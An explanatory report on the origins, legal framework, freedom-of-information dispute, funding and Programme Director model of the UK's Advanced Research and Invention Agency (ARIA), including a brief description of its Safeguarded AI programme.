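# The founding of ARIA and the design of its Programme Director model

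## What is ARIA, and where did the idea come from?

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that pays for research with a high chance of failure and a large payoff if it succeeds. A 2022 Act of Parliament provided for the agency, which formally began in January 2023 with an initial £800 million of public money. ARIA has no laboratories. It hires scientists and engineers for a few years at a time as Programme Directors, and each of them chooses a field, designs a research programme and decides which outside teams to fund. ARIA is small by the standards of British science. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, was spending £7 billion a year when the physicist Richard Jones assessed the plan for the new agency in *UK ARPA* (2020).

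The plan came mainly from Dominic Cummings, who directed the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 EU referendum and was Prime Minister Boris Johnson's chief adviser from July 2019 to November 2020. He disclaimed credit for the idea, telling MPs that scientists had been saying for decades that Britain should learn from an American agency of the 1960s.

### The American model

The US government founded that agency, ARPA, in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite. It is part of the Department of Defense, and became DARPA in 1972 when it added "Defense" to its name. In April 2021, three witnesses explained how DARPA works to the MPs examining the ARIA Bill (House of Commons, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (Second sitting)*, 2021). They were Peter Highnam, then DARPA's deputy director; Regina Dugan, a former director who by then ran Wellcome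 Leap, a health research funder; and Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT.

DARPA has only three layers: a front office, a set of technical offices, and the programme managers. The managers come from universities, companies and investment firms, and they arrive, in Highnam's phrase, with "an expiration date" on their badge. A new manager must make the case for a programme by answering the Heilmeier questions, named after a 1970s director. The questions are, roughly, what the programme is trying to do, how people do it today, what is new in the approach, who would care if it worked, and what it would cost to find out. Highnam called answering them well the creative act in the whole model. Once the front office approves, the manager advertises the goal and outside teams compete to work on it. The manager then monitors the winners, changes the teams if necessary, and closes the programme at the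 end.

Most public research funding works differently. At a funder such as UKRI, researchers usually propose the projects, and a panel of peer reviewers scores them against each other. Dugan said that DARPA avoids such rankings because they favour the most conservative proposals. Its managers identify the proposals that could help reach the goal, then build a programme from among them with a deliberate mix of disciplines and risks. A proposal that would have come tenth in a ranking can get in because it covers an approach nobody else is trying. The drawback is that a programme depends on one person's judgement. Dugan conceded that programmes take on the character of whoever directs them, and that DARPA has no institutional memory, so new managers sometimes retry what their predecessors abandoned. She thought that was partly a strength, since the science may have moved on.

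### Cummings's case

Cummings pressed for a British ARPA well before he had the power to create one. In a 2017 blog post quoted by StatNano (2019), he wrote that a Britain preparing to leave the EU "should think hard" about ARPA's example. A 47-page paper followed in 2018. According to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), it proposed a British ARPA for machine learning, robotics, energy, neuroscience, genetics and ideas that seemed "crazy", as the internet once had. He cared more about the form of the organisation than the choice of fields. In *On the referendum #31* (2019), he argued that governments fail with new technology mainly because their management is so hard to change, and that innovation is more likely when a new body gets the job, as with the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

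Much of his evidence came from ARPA's computing office. J. C. R. Licklider took charge of it in 1962 and began funding people who shared his vision of personal, interactive computers joined in a worldwide network. Robert Taylor, a later head of the office, started the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. He then moved to Xerox PARC, the photocopier company's research centre in Palo Alto, where his group helped create the personal computer.

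Cummings drew lessons from this history when he gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 17 March 2021 (*Oral evidence*, 2021). He said individuals have to choose what to fund, because a committee in search of consensus will never back such ideas. His example was Taylor, who got the ARPANET started by walking into the director's office for a chat. He also said that funders need time to go out and find problems, and that they should pay for teams that build software or tools as well as people who write papers. He imagined ARIA finding a new Licklider and giving them £50 million a year for ten years, and he thought about two-thirds of projects, perhaps more, ought to fail. He argued that the sums could be modest because, by his account, the computing work cost a few hundred million dollars over 15 years and created tens of trillions in value.

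All this depends heavily on who controls the money. Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP, asked how a director and a handful of trustees would avoid being fooled by cranks. Cummings offered no procedure and said only that the people had to be picked very carefully. Veterans of ARPA had told him that great funders are rarer than Nobel prizewinners, and he called a bad choice of leader "the most obvious way in which it will fail".

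The link to Brexit was procurement, the rules on how public bodies buy things and award contracts. Cummings described the British system as an EU framework that Whitehall had "gold-plated", and said that in early 2020, as Covid spread, no part of the state could make rapid decisions on science funding free of EU procurement and state aid law. Kernohan, in *Dominic Cummings on ARIA and research funding*, read the testimony as the story of a whole career, in which Vote Leave itself was a means of escaping those rules. But leaving the EU could not have removed many of the obstacles Cummings complained of, because they were British: the Treasury's business cases, civil service pay scales, peer review committees, and a form asking pure mathematicians to predict the impact of their work, which took him 18 months to abolish from inside Downing Street.

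He also told the committee that the agency had been a condition of his taking the job. On the Sunday before Johnson became prime minister, in Cummings's living room, Cummings asked Johnson to be "deadly serious" about getting Brexit done and avoiding a second referendum, to double the science budget, to create "some ARPA-like entity", and to back Cummings in changing how Whitehall works. Cummings said Johnson answered "Deal". Nobody else was in the room, so the story rests on Cummings's word.

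He wanted the agency to have "extreme freedom". It would be exempt from the normal rules on procurement, state aid, hiring and pay, and from the Treasury's approval process. A director and at most four trustees would run it, and ministers would have no role in its spending decisions. He said the government should not bother creating the agency if it meant to put it inside UKRI. The Bill disappointed him because it contained "too many restrictions", and he was not confident about how the agency would turn out.

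DARPA's own people did not describe their agency in these terms. When Chi Onwurah, the shadow minister, asked Highnam whether DARPA had extreme freedom, he replied that it had some special authorities that let it move faster, "but with oversight". It works under federal law, with conflict-of-interest rules and rigorous technical and financial reviews. Azoulay added that managers are also checked informally, because they know they will soon need another job and want to return to their old field with their reputations intact. Cummings's counter-example was General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and often committed huge sums on a handshake. Cummings said that Congress later went through the accounts and found no corruption. The MP Carol Monaghan pointed out that this was a wartime project with one target. Dugan did defend one kind of freedom without reservation. She said that nobody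 outside the agency can dictate its programmes, because finding a goal that is both ambitious and reachable is the hardest thing its technical staff do. Her argument supports letting the agency choose its research, and it does not depend on lifting the rules about how public money is spent.

### From promise to agency

As soon as the plan became public, some academics feared that Cummings would bypass the existing funders or reshape the whole system to his own taste, according to Times Higher Education's *Tories plan UK science funding agency modelled on US Darpa* (2019). The plan moved slowly, which Cummings blamed on Brexit, then the pandemic, then the Treasury. After a year of discussion, the Treasury decided in autumn 2020 that the agency didn't need an Act of Parliament. Cummings said Treasury officials feared that every other public body would ask for the same freedoms.

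| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2019 | The government announces the plan in the Queen's Speech |
| November 2019 | The Conservatives repeat the promise in their election manifesto |
| 11 March 2020 | Rishi Sunak, the Chancellor, allots £800 million in the Budget |
| November 2020 | Cummings leaves Downing Street |
| 19 February 2021 | Ministers announce the agency under the name ARIA |
| March 2021 | The government publishes the Bill |
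| February 2022 | Ministers name Peter Highnam as first chief executive; the Bill becomes law |
| July 2022 | Ministers name Ilan Gur as chief executive and Matt Clifford as chair |
| January 2023 | ARIA formally comes into being |

Highnam, who had explained DARPA to the Bill Committee, withdrew before he started. Cummings had suggested scientists such as the physicist Michael Nielsen and the mathematician Tim Gowers for the top job. The government chose Gur, a materials scientist who had founded a fellowship for scientists starting companies and had been a programme director at ARPA-E, the American energy agency modelled on DARPA. Clifford, who has since resigned, came from start-up investing. The second chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist who had run one of DARPA's technical offices, was ARIA's first leader from DARPA itself.

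### Did ARPA achieve what its admirers say?

Terence Kealey, a biochemist and former vice-chancellor of the University of Buckingham, thought Britain was copying a failure. In *No to ARPA* (2020), a paper for the free-market Adam Smith Institute, he bases his case on the order of events. During the 1960s ARPA funded pure, unrestricted research. Then Senator Mike Mansfield pushed through two amendments, in 1969–70 and 1973, that confined the agency to defence. Its computer scientists left for Xerox PARC, where they produced windows, pop-up menus and the laser printer with private funding. On this reading, the personal computer arrived because Congress had restricted ARPA.

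Kealey also cites Project Hindsight, a 1969 Pentagon study that traced 700 research "events" behind twenty weapons systems and classed only two of the events as pure science. He also disputes the usual economic case for public funding, that firms will not pay for discoveries their rivals can copy, because it assumes that copying is cheap. He cites a study of 48 products in which copying cost on average 65% as much as the original innovation. On his argument, private firms therefore have good reason to do research, and he argued in the *Spectator* that a state agency draws scarce researchers away from them.

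The dates do not support Kealey's argument. According to Fong, in *ARPA Does Windows*, PARC completed the Alto, from which both the Macintosh and Windows descend, in 1973. Kealey gives most of the credit to the 1973 amendment, but the Alto's designers must have joined PARC before it. The earlier amendment fits better and may well have helped Xerox to recruit. Even so, according to the passage Kealey quotes in support, the recruits "had been ARPA-funded", so they learned their trade with ARPA's support. The ARPANET was running by the end of 1969. The mouse, which Kealey credits to PARC, came from Douglas Engelbart's ARPA-funded laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute, and Engelbart showed it in public in 1968.

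Kealey's account of ARPA's purpose also changes. The 2020 paper says the US government set up ARPA to fund pure science, but *History suggests the 'British ARPA' will be a wasteful failure* (Kealey, 2021) says the government set it up to fund technology and scientists later captured it. The 2021 article also calls £800 million too small to do much good. If so, it is too small to draw many researchers out of industry.

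The timing of the agency's successes is a bigger problem for Cummings's account of ARPA's decline. Cummings told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that a change in 1975 had made the agency bureaucratic and less able to fund anything like the internet. Yet his own blog post, *On the referendum #31*, credits DARPA in the 1970s with sparking stealth aircraft, satellite positioning and precision weapons, and Dugan told MPs that the agency made its pivotal investments in mRNA vaccines while she was director, decades later. DARPA kept succeeding after it had lost much of the freedom that Cummings thought essential. Something else must have contributed to its success, and a second group of critics believed they had identified it.

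### An agency without a customer

In *A British Advanced Research Projects Agency?*, Emma Salisbury (2020), who was researching the American military-industrial complex for a doctorate, emphasised the Pentagon's role as "customer of first resort", buying new technology before any private market for it existed. Cummings had studied how Licklider managed research but overlooked the Pentagon's role as a buyer. When the government published its plans in 2021, Salisbury made the point again by comparing DARPA's American imitators. The intelligence agencies' version had done well, with a clear mission and a committed customer, while the energy version, ARPA-E, had neither and had struggled. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the science committee, called the British plan "a brand in search of a product".

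Azoulay gave the objection some support in the House of Commons hearing. He said that DARPA's projects have more or less one customer, whereas a breakthrough from ARPA-E has to fit into an industry of many energy companies with different interests. He had also looked for a mission in the Bill and found none. Highnam knew of only one faithful copy of DARPA, the intelligence agency where he had worked. He warned that if you change the key elements, "you get something else". But ARIA has all the elements he listed, which were temporary staff, work organised in projects, and no fixed assets.

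The best reply is that a single buyer is only one of several ways to get research into use. Dugan said that some DARPA programmes go straight to the armed forces, while others are commercialised and the military buys the product later. ARPA-E set up a technology-to-market group to plan for this early, and some of its projects become start-up companies. The objection also depends on ARPA-E having a worse record than it does. Salisbury herself had cited a National Academies review that found significant progress. Cummings did not want ARIA to have a client department at all. He wanted it to be free to work across all of science, and he thought the Department of Health, the obvious candidate in 2021, had just shown during the pandemic that it could not buy things competently.

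The objection still applies because ARIA's scope is so broad. ARPA-E can maintain a team of specialists in bringing products to market because everything it funds concerns energy. Azoulay warned that such a team needs "a certain scale within a certain scope", and that scattered projects make it much harder to build. ARIA, with a fraction of DARPA's budget and no set field, has since turned to outside organisations, its Activation Partners, for much of this work. They may find buyers for a programme's results, but they do not guarantee one, as the Pentagon often could for DARPA.

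Salisbury also feared that an agency so closely tied to Cummings might not survive a change of government, and she imagined an incoming Labour administration abolishing it. Labour took office in July 2024 and kept the agency. That gave ARIA more time, which it will need. Azoulay told MPs that nobody would know for at least 15 years (2038, counting from January 2023) whether it had fulfilled its purpose, and that even this might be too optimistic.

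## What did the 2022 Act give the agency, and what did it exempt it from?

The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* became law on 24 February 2022. It is short, with 14 sections and three schedules, and mostly sets out what ARIA may do. ARIA may carry out scientific research, develop and exploit scientific knowledge, and collect, share and publish that knowledge. It may do the work itself or pay others to do it. The Act's definition of science includes technology and the social sciences. The Act names no mission, a gap Azoulay had noticed in the Bill.

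ARIA can give support as grants, loans, prizes or investments in companies, and it can transfer property such as patents. It can attach conditions, including repayment. It can also fund work abroad, though it must "have regard to the desirability" of benefiting the UK through economic growth, innovation or a better quality of life. This means ARIA must consider the benefit to the UK, but it does not have to show that each award will produce one.

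UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* (2021) reports that peers defeated the government by 166 votes to 153 on 14 December 2021. Their amendment would have let ARIA convert its support for a company into shares. For ten years, the company would also have needed ARIA's consent to move certain intellectual property abroad. The Commons removed the amendment by 304 votes to 208, as City A.M. reported in *Equity interest requirement removed from new £800m taxpayer-funded research agency*. ARIA can still choose to take shares or write similar conditions into its contracts.

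Under section 3, a single sentence on "tolerance to failure", ARIA "may give particular weight" to the potential large benefits of research with a high risk of failure. Clifford told MPs in September 2025 that this wording helped in ARIA's dealings with the National Audit Office (NAO), the public spending watchdog (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025)). A year earlier he had told peers that he would be comfortable if all but one of the early programmes missed their objectives, because Parliament had mandated that level of risk (House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2024)). "Mandated" overstates the clause, which permits ARIA to favour risky research but does not require it to.

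The Act never mentions Programme Directors. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) described the role, calling it "Programme Manager" and promising it "significant autonomy", but the notes are not part of the law, and Parliament did not endorse them. The legal basis for the job is a paragraph in Schedule 1 that lets ARIA delegate any of its functions to a board member, an authorised member of staff or a committee, on whatever terms it likes. ARIA could therefore hand the choice of projects to a peer review panel, or scrap the post, without asking Parliament. The fixed term for Programme Directors is also ARIA's own policy. The only member of staff whose term the Act limits is the chief executive, who can be appointed for up to five years at a time and no more than twice.

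### What ministers kept

The Act requires a board of at least nine people, most of them from outside the staff, whereas Cummings had wanted a director and at most four trustees. The Secretary of State, the minister in charge of the sponsor department, appoints the chair and most of the other outside members, and can remove these appointees on any grounds the minister considers appropriate. The chair chooses the executives on the board, except the first chief executive, whom the minister chose. Ministers can block the chair's choices only for reasons of national security.

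Ministers can direct ARIA's work only on grounds of national security. They can order it to drop a project or a partner, for example, and ARIA must comply. ARIA must also give ministers any information they request in connection with their functions towards the agency, even if it had promised to keep that information confidential. The exceptions are for data protection and legal privilege.

The Act exempts ARIA from procurement rules but grants none of the other exemptions Cummings had asked for. ARIA can hire whom it likes below board level, but it needs the minister's consent on pay. The Act does not exempt ARIA from the rules on subsidies, and it does not mention the Treasury.

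Ministers cannot dissolve ARIA by regulation until February 2032, ten years after the Act passed. Even then, they must consult the agency and win a vote in both Houses. This protects ARIA from a hostile minister, but Parliament could repeal the Act at any time. A government could also withhold the agency's funding, because the Act permits the minister to fund it but doesn't require it. The protection ends six years before the earliest date at which Azoulay would judge the agency.

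### Buying without the procurement rules

A public body making a purchase above a set value normally has to follow one of the procedures in procurement law. The government's *Guidance Covered Procurement* lists these as competitive tendering, a direct award to one supplier, and buying through a framework, which is a standing agreement with approved suppliers. The law allows direct awards only in limited circumstances, so competition is the usual route.

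In 2022 the public procurement rules were in the Public Contracts Regulations 2015 and a Scottish equivalent. Both applied to "contracting authorities", and the ARIA Act changed the definition of that term to exclude ARIA. The Procurement Act 2023, which replaced the 2015 regulations for most public bodies, preserves ARIA's exemption by listing it as an "excluded authority", alongside MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The 2023 Act came into force on 24 February 2025, according to the law firm TLT's *When do the UK public procurement rules apply?*.

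In a March 2021 policy statement, the government said the exemption from procurement law would let programme managers "quickly access suppliers such as those producing new scientific equipment". The exemption helps only when ARIA buys equipment or services, or commissions research under a contract. Procurement law doesn't cover research grants because they are not purchases, so UKRI does not have to run a tender before it gives a university a grant either. Peers tabled an amendment to put ARIA back under the rules, as UK Parliament's list for the December 2021 debate shows, but it never became law.

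### The dispute over freedom of information

Ministers kept ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act by leaving it off the list of bodies to which that law applies, rather than by writing an exemption into the 2022 Act. Several other laws, including the Data Protection Act 2018, use the same definition of a public authority, so the drafters had to add ARIA to them by name to make sure they covered it. The civic technology charity mySociety, in *Freedom of Information is good, and stops bad things happening* (2022), named the Queen and MI5 among the few other exclusions.

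The government's main argument was that ARIA, which its policy statement called "a small body with minimal administrative capacity", should not be burdened with processing freedom of information requests. Officials expected a number of requests out of proportion to the agency's size, according to openDemocracy's *Labour calls on government to come clean in secrecy row*. They added that the National Audit Office, select committees and an annual report would provide enough scrutiny.

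Critics replied that ministers had produced no evidence that freedom of information requests would burden the agency. The Campaign for Freedom of Information found that comparable research councils received fewer than 50 requests a year on average. It also pointed out that the law already protects commercial secrets and research interests (Statewatch, *New research agency must not be exempt from freedom of information law*). Ed Miliband, then Labour's shadow business secretary, noted that DARPA is subject to the US Freedom of Information Act. One peer warned that the exemption would "engender mistrust" (Research Professional News, *Peer says exempting Aria from FOI rules engenders mistrust*, 2021).

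The figure for the research councils weakens the government's case but does not refute it, because a new agency that Cummings had proposed, with a brief to fund unusual research, was likely to attract more freedom of information requests than an established council.

John Womersley, a physicist who once ran one of those councils, had a better argument for the exemption. In *Freedom of information rules are a poor tool for scrutinising research funding*, he called freedom of information "more of an operational issue than a tenet of faith". He argued that ARIA would have many failures to own up to, and that the civil service tends to punish failure more than it rewards success, which can paralyse officials. This fits the purpose of section 3 much better than a complaint about paperwork. A difficulty is that the US freedom of information law dates from 1966, so DARPA has worked under it since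 before the ARPANET.

On 14 December 2021, the House of Lords voted 134 to 126 against an amendment to make ARIA a public authority under the Freedom of Information Act, according to UK Parliament. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, moved the amendment, and 64 Labour peers voted for it. Baroness Chapman, speaking for Labour, called the government's determination to keep ARIA's decisions secret "worrying" and said it was a matter of principle.

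Parliament voted without seeing the government's evidence for excluding the agency from freedom of information law. In May 2021 openDemocracy, a news website, asked for the material behind the exclusion from the business department, which refused, saying ministers needed a "safe space" to debate policy. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, ordered the department to release the material on 29 April 2022, two months after the Bill became law. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2022), the Commissioner wrote that disclosure would have helped the public debate, and found "an apparent contradiction" in copying DARPA while departing from DARPA's position on information requests.

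The Commissioner had read the papers and reported that they contained little relevant material, spread across three documents, and that some of it was already public. The department argued that part of this material was commentary on the decision and how people would receive it, rather than evidence. After the papers came out in July 2022, openDemocracy's *Revealed* quoted experts who said the papers "confirm how weak the government's case is". openDemocracy was a party to the dispute, but the Commissioner's description also suggests that ministers had little evidence for the decision.

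Other requesters had less success. On the same day in April, the ICO let the department withhold its answer to an earlier request about ARIA, and in November 2022 it let the department withhold ministers' emails and instant messages about the exclusion.

### What outsiders can still find out

The separate Environmental Information Regulations, which let anyone ask a public body for information about the environment, do apply to ARIA. Peter Geoghegan and Lucas Amin, journalists at the investigative site Democracy for Sale, used them in August 2024. According to Prospect's *The weekly constitutional*, ARIA replied that the material they wanted was not environmental information, and repeated this in October after an internal review. The ICO disagreed, and ARIA then released everything except a small portion that it considered commercially sensitive. In March 2025, ICO (2025) upheld that redaction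 but found that ARIA had broken the rule requiring an answer within 20 working days.

In July 2025 Clement-Jones asked the government about ARIA's handling of an environmental request. He read out Chapman's words from 2021 and asked whether Labour, now in power, would bring ARIA under the Freedom of Information Act (Hansard's *Tuesday 8th July 2025* (2025)). Lord Vallance, the science minister and a former member of ARIA's board, said there were "no plans" to do so and called ARIA "a unique organisation with unique freedoms".

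Two of the Labour peers who spoke had also changed their tone since voting in 2021 to apply the Freedom of Information Act to ARIA. Lord Watts worried that someone could use AI to generate 100,000 requests in half an hour, and Lord Reid recalled that Tony Blair had called that Act his worst mistake.

Vallance also gave the first real figure for the burden when he said that ARIA had spent 300 hours over the previous few months on environmental requests alone. That is about eight weeks' work for one person, a nuisance for a small agency but hardly crippling. Being subject to the Freedom of Information Act would surely add to the work, but that Act already applies to parish councils, most of which are far smaller than ARIA.

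His other arguments were weaker. He said that ARIA "fully complies" with the environmental rules, four months after the ICO had found it in breach of the deadline. He also said other countries had failed to copy ARPA because they kept everything "on too short a leash". When Clement-Jones pointed out that DARPA is subject to information requests, Vallance replied that DARPA is much larger. A larger agency may handle requests more easily, but that does not explain why they would restrain ARIA's research when they have not restrained DARPA's.

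The ARIA Act does require some openness. ARIA must produce accounts and a report on its work every year. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the NAO, examines and certifies the accounts, and the minister puts both documents before Parliament. ARIA's papers are public records, and the Parliamentary Ombudsman can investigate complaints against it. Anyone can also send a freedom of information request to the sponsor department, which is how openDemocracy got its papers.

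ARIA publishes more than the Act requires. According to Vallance, it discloses who receives programme funding, what it spends on its own operations and how its money is divided between regions. ARIA also publishes its programme theses for comment. Gur told MPs in September 2025 that the exemption was "not a mandate to operate in secret", but Democracy for Sale, in its account of the environmental case, described ARIA as "purpose built to be shrouded in secrecy". The record supports Gur on the routine publication of spending and the journalists on what happened when somebody asked for a document that ARIA had not chosen to release, a situation that only a right to request information deals with.

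### The money

Early accounts described ARIA's initial £800 million as funding for four years (mySociety's *New research agency exempt from scrutiny*, 2021) or for the parliament due to end in 2024. Delays in setting up the agency made either timetable impossible. By September 2025 it had committed about £450 million to research programmes, according to Gur.

The Treasury's 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, gave ARIA at least £1 billion. Chi Onwurah, then chair of the Commons science committee, described this as £1 billion over five years and compared it with DARPA's $4 billion a year. On her figures, ARIA's annual budget would be about a fifteenth of DARPA's at the exchange rate of the time.

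ARIA's funding comes through its sponsor department. This was initially the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which the government broke up in February 2023, a few weeks after ARIA opened. The new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took over. A peer still described ARIA as a DSIT body in January 2026, in a debate that appears in Westminster Brief's *Environmental Improvement Plan 2025*.

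The most valuable financial freedom is the single business case. A public body that wants to start a large programme usually has to write a business case, which sets out the costs, benefits and alternatives, and get its department or the Treasury to approve it. ARIA has one business case for the whole agency, which the government approved once, so it does not need permission each time a Programme Director wants to launch a programme. Gur told the committee that seeking approval each time would be almost impossible because the plans keep changing. ARIA was preparing six or seven programmes for the following six months, and he expected to turn down at least one of them.

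Kit Malthouse, a Conservative MP and former minister, asked a dozen questions to find out whether the arrangement worked like that in practice. He knew from the Metropolitan Police that officials often exert control when a public body asks for its cash. Clifford said that ARIA also draws its money as it needs it and explains what the money is for, but that nobody has to approve the request. Gur called it "a finance-to-finance conversation". Malthouse asked whether DSIT had demanded savings from ARIA during the previous year's efficiency drive. Clifford said no, and Gur was not aware of any such demand.

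The Treasury does examine ARIA's budget, but at longer intervals. Clifford described extensive negotiations while the agency was being set up, and Gur described intensive scrutiny during the Spending Review. Between these reviews, ARIA's leaders meet senior DSIT officials every month or two.

None of this is in the Act. Section 4 lets the minister attach conditions to grants to ARIA, and according to the explanatory notes such conditions typically require a body to follow *Managing Public Money*, the Treasury's rulebook. ARIA's freedom to act depends on a delegation agreement and a framework agreement with the government. Such agreements set out which decisions a public body can take alone. Ministers would need to change the law to put ARIA back under procurement rules, but they could tighten its financial controls by rewriting an agreement. Malthouse suggested that the Treasury might one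 day lose patience. Clifford replied that officials had so far respected both the letter and the spirit of the arrangement.

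## What does a Programme Director do, from appointment to funded projects?

A Programme Director steers tens of millions of pounds of public money towards a technical goal but does none of the research. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in September 2025 that it is a "hybrid CEO, VC and PI role". The director sets a goal as a chief executive would, backs some teams and drops others as a venture capitalist would, and, like the principal investigator who leads a research project, has to know the science well enough to argue with the people doing it. Unlike a grant officer at UKRI, the director starts with the idea and then looks for researchers to pursue it.

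The appointment usually lasts three years, with a possible extension of two. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) argues that the deadline makes directors cut projects that aren't working, and that turnover keeps bringing in new people and ideas. Directors can also return to their own fields afterwards. Fisher, who had worked to a time limit at DARPA, called a fixed term "an invitation to be bold". Suraj Bramhavar directs Scaling Compute, a programme on new kinds of hardware for AI. Before that, he ran a company that grew out of his own government-funded research. He said running the company had forced him to trade long-term impact against near-term profit, and that ARIA offered more creative freedom.

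### Recruitment

ARIA hires directors in cohorts, through an open call roughly every other year. In *Inside ARIA, the UK's Bet to Build Scientific Revolutions* (2025), an interview for Asimov Press, Gur told Eric Gilliam that he expected the number to settle at 15 to 20. The first eight were at work by late 2023. They included a plant scientist, a quantum physicist who had turned to neuroscience, and an electrochemist, according to Coe's *ARIA picks its top team*.

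About three-quarters of that cohort had mainly academic backgrounds, so ARIA aimed its second call at industry and start-ups. The second cohort, which joined in April 2025, includes Nathan Wolfe, a virologist who moved from Stanford, and a director from the drug company AstraZeneca. Gur told the committee that entrepreneurs are quicker to see where the value will be, but that too much attention to the commercial outcome would rule out the most speculative work, so he wanted a mixture.

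Applications for the third cohort closed on 28 September 2026. ARIA scheduled online interviews for October and November and a finalists' day for 10 December. The new directors will start in May 2027. Fisher told applicants they did not need a fully formed plan.

Besides expertise, Gur said, ARIA looks for an adaptive mindset and independence of thought, and it puts both to use straight away. When the second cohort arrived with strong ideas for programmes, ARIA told them to come up with at least one other idea before working on the one they had brought. Gur wanted them to ask the simple questions a beginner would ask about a subject. He gave the example of Jenny Read, a vision scientist from Newcastle University in the first cohort, who at first thought vision science had something to offer robotics but came to believe that the hardware mattered more.

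The rule takes up part of a Programme Director's short term, but it guards against the risk that a specialist given £50 million will spend it on research they would have done anyway.

### Choosing a field

Programme Directors in the first two cohorts began by defining an opportunity space. ARIA (2023) set three criteria for a space. It must be important if true, meaning it could give society a significant new capability. It must also be under-explored, meaning it gets less attention than its possible benefits deserve, and ripe, meaning that new people, ideas or money could make a real difference now.

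ARIA's worked example was a space on robot bodies. ARIA argued that it was important because the share of people aged 65 and over will triple between 2000 and 2100, leaving too few workers for physically demanding jobs. It was under-explored because robots' "brains" were improving while their bodies held them back. It was ripe because progress in AI, materials and manufacturing had made new designs possible.

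None of the criteria directly addresses how likely the research is to work. Gur defended this in his interview with Gilliam, saying that nobody can know this about a speculative programme in advance, but an agency can make sure it is betting in a productive direction. He said he wasn't worried at all about whether ARIA had picked the right programme on plants. Perhaps he should have been a little worried, because many programmes in a field as broad as plant engineering could be bad ones.

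The work of David Dalrymple ("davidad") illustrates the process from start to finish. He is a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and had spent five years thinking about how mathematics could make AI trustworthy. His opportunity space, Mathematics for Safe AI, came out on 23 November 2023. Dalrymple (2023) starts from the problem that nobody yet knows how to ensure that powerful AI systems behave as intended in the real world, and suggests that combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs might solve it.

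New directors will no longer have to start this way. In August 2026 ARIA merged its 14 opportunity spaces into seven, according to a statement by Fisher that The Sociable quoted. Fisher gave her reasons in ARIA's *Opportunity spaces: three years in*. She had noticed directors in different fields converging on the same technologies and engineering problems, and she thought broader spaces would let several of them work on related ideas. ARIA's *Opportunity spaces* web page now lists 16 programmes:

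| Opportunity space | Programmes |
|---|---|
| Programmable Physiology | Sustained Viral Resilience; Precision Mitochondria |
| Scalable Neural Interfaces | Precision Neurotechnologies; Massively Scalable Neurotechnologies |
| Trust Everything, Everywhere | Scaling Trust; Safeguarded AI |
| Nature-Inspired Computation | Scaling Compute; Olfactory Perception |
| Abundant Manufacturing | Synthetic Plants; Universal Fabricators |
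| Adaptive Machines | Robot Dexterity; Robot Locomotion; Enduring Atmospheric Platforms |
| Resilient Climate and Ecosystems | Forecasting Tipping Points; Accelerated Adaptation; Exploring Climate Cooling |

The change didn't affect existing programmes or funding, but it removed part of what made the job unusual. In April 2025, ARIA still promised directors creative control within "the opportunity spaces they've defined" on its *Funding opportunities* page. The third cohort will work within spaces that ARIA has already defined. The limits are loose, because almost any biomedical project could probably fit under Programmable Physiology, and Fisher said ARIA would create new spaces when new frontiers emerged. Directors can also start designing programmes on their first day instead of spending months defining a space, which is a good trade-off for someone with only three years, though less so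 for anyone whose idea fits none of the seven spaces.

### From a field to a programme

A director next tests ideas on the people who might carry them out. Angie Burnett, a plant physiologist, wanted to bring synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, into agriculture. Leading synthetic biologists told her that plants were too hard, partly because they carry multiple copies of their genome. She held a workshop for about 50 people from the two fields, most of whom had met about five of the others before. Gur told Gilliam about at least two cases in which researchers who had thought plants a waste of time later built collaborations on them. One director in the second cohort prepared for a workshop by holding one first with 20 or 30 AI agents, each standing in for an expert, to find the weaknesses in her idea before real scientists did.

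The director then writes a programme thesis, which ARIA publishes for comment through an online form. Under a new set of tests, the programme must change what people think is possible or valuable, have the potential for massive social and economic returns, and be unlikely to happen without ARIA. Clifford described a stricter version to the committee, in which ARIA should run a programme only if its success would justify the agency's existence even if everything else failed.

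After this, the director asks for internal approval of the budget and the launch. The request must address the programme's ethical and social questions. ARIA's executives make the decision. ARIA keeps board members and outside advisers out of research funding decisions and does not show them the proposals.

Dalrymple published his thesis in early 2024, and the programme, Safeguarded AI, got £59 million. He wanted to build what ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) calls a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps other AI systems within agreed limits when they do a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. The method has four steps:

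1. People and AI systems build a mathematical model of the grid.
2. People write a specification of what is acceptable, for example a ceiling on the probability of a harmful outcome.
3. An AI system designs a controller for the grid, along with a proof that the controller meets the specification.
4. A small, trusted program checks the proof.

This approach is attractive because people have to trust only the checker, the model and the specification, not the AI system that did the work. But a correct proof offers little protection if the model leaves out something that matters on the real grid.

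The programme originally had three parts. One would build the tools for writing models and checking proofs, another would train AI systems to use those tools, and the third would try the method on real problems.

### Programmes and seeds

ARIA spends most of its research money on programmes like this one. In April 2025 it put their size at £50 million to £80 million each. Eight programmes of that size, one for each of the first directors, would cost £400 million to £640 million, or between half and four-fifths of the agency's first £800 million. ARIA had committed about £450 million by September 2025, towards the lower end of that range.

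At those prices, ARIA could not afford many more directors, because 20 directors running one programme each would cost between £1 billion and £1.6 billion. ARIA has since widened the range. Its workshop notice, *Trust Everything Everywhere*, invited researchers to help explore programmes of £10 million to £100 million. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists nearly £50 million for Scaling Trust, a programme in that space on how AI agents can deal with one another securely.

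Opportunity seeds are much smaller than programmes, at £10,000 to £500,000 each, and can last up to three years. They fund individual projects that fit the opportunity space but fall outside the director's programme, so they hedge against the director having picked the wrong approach.

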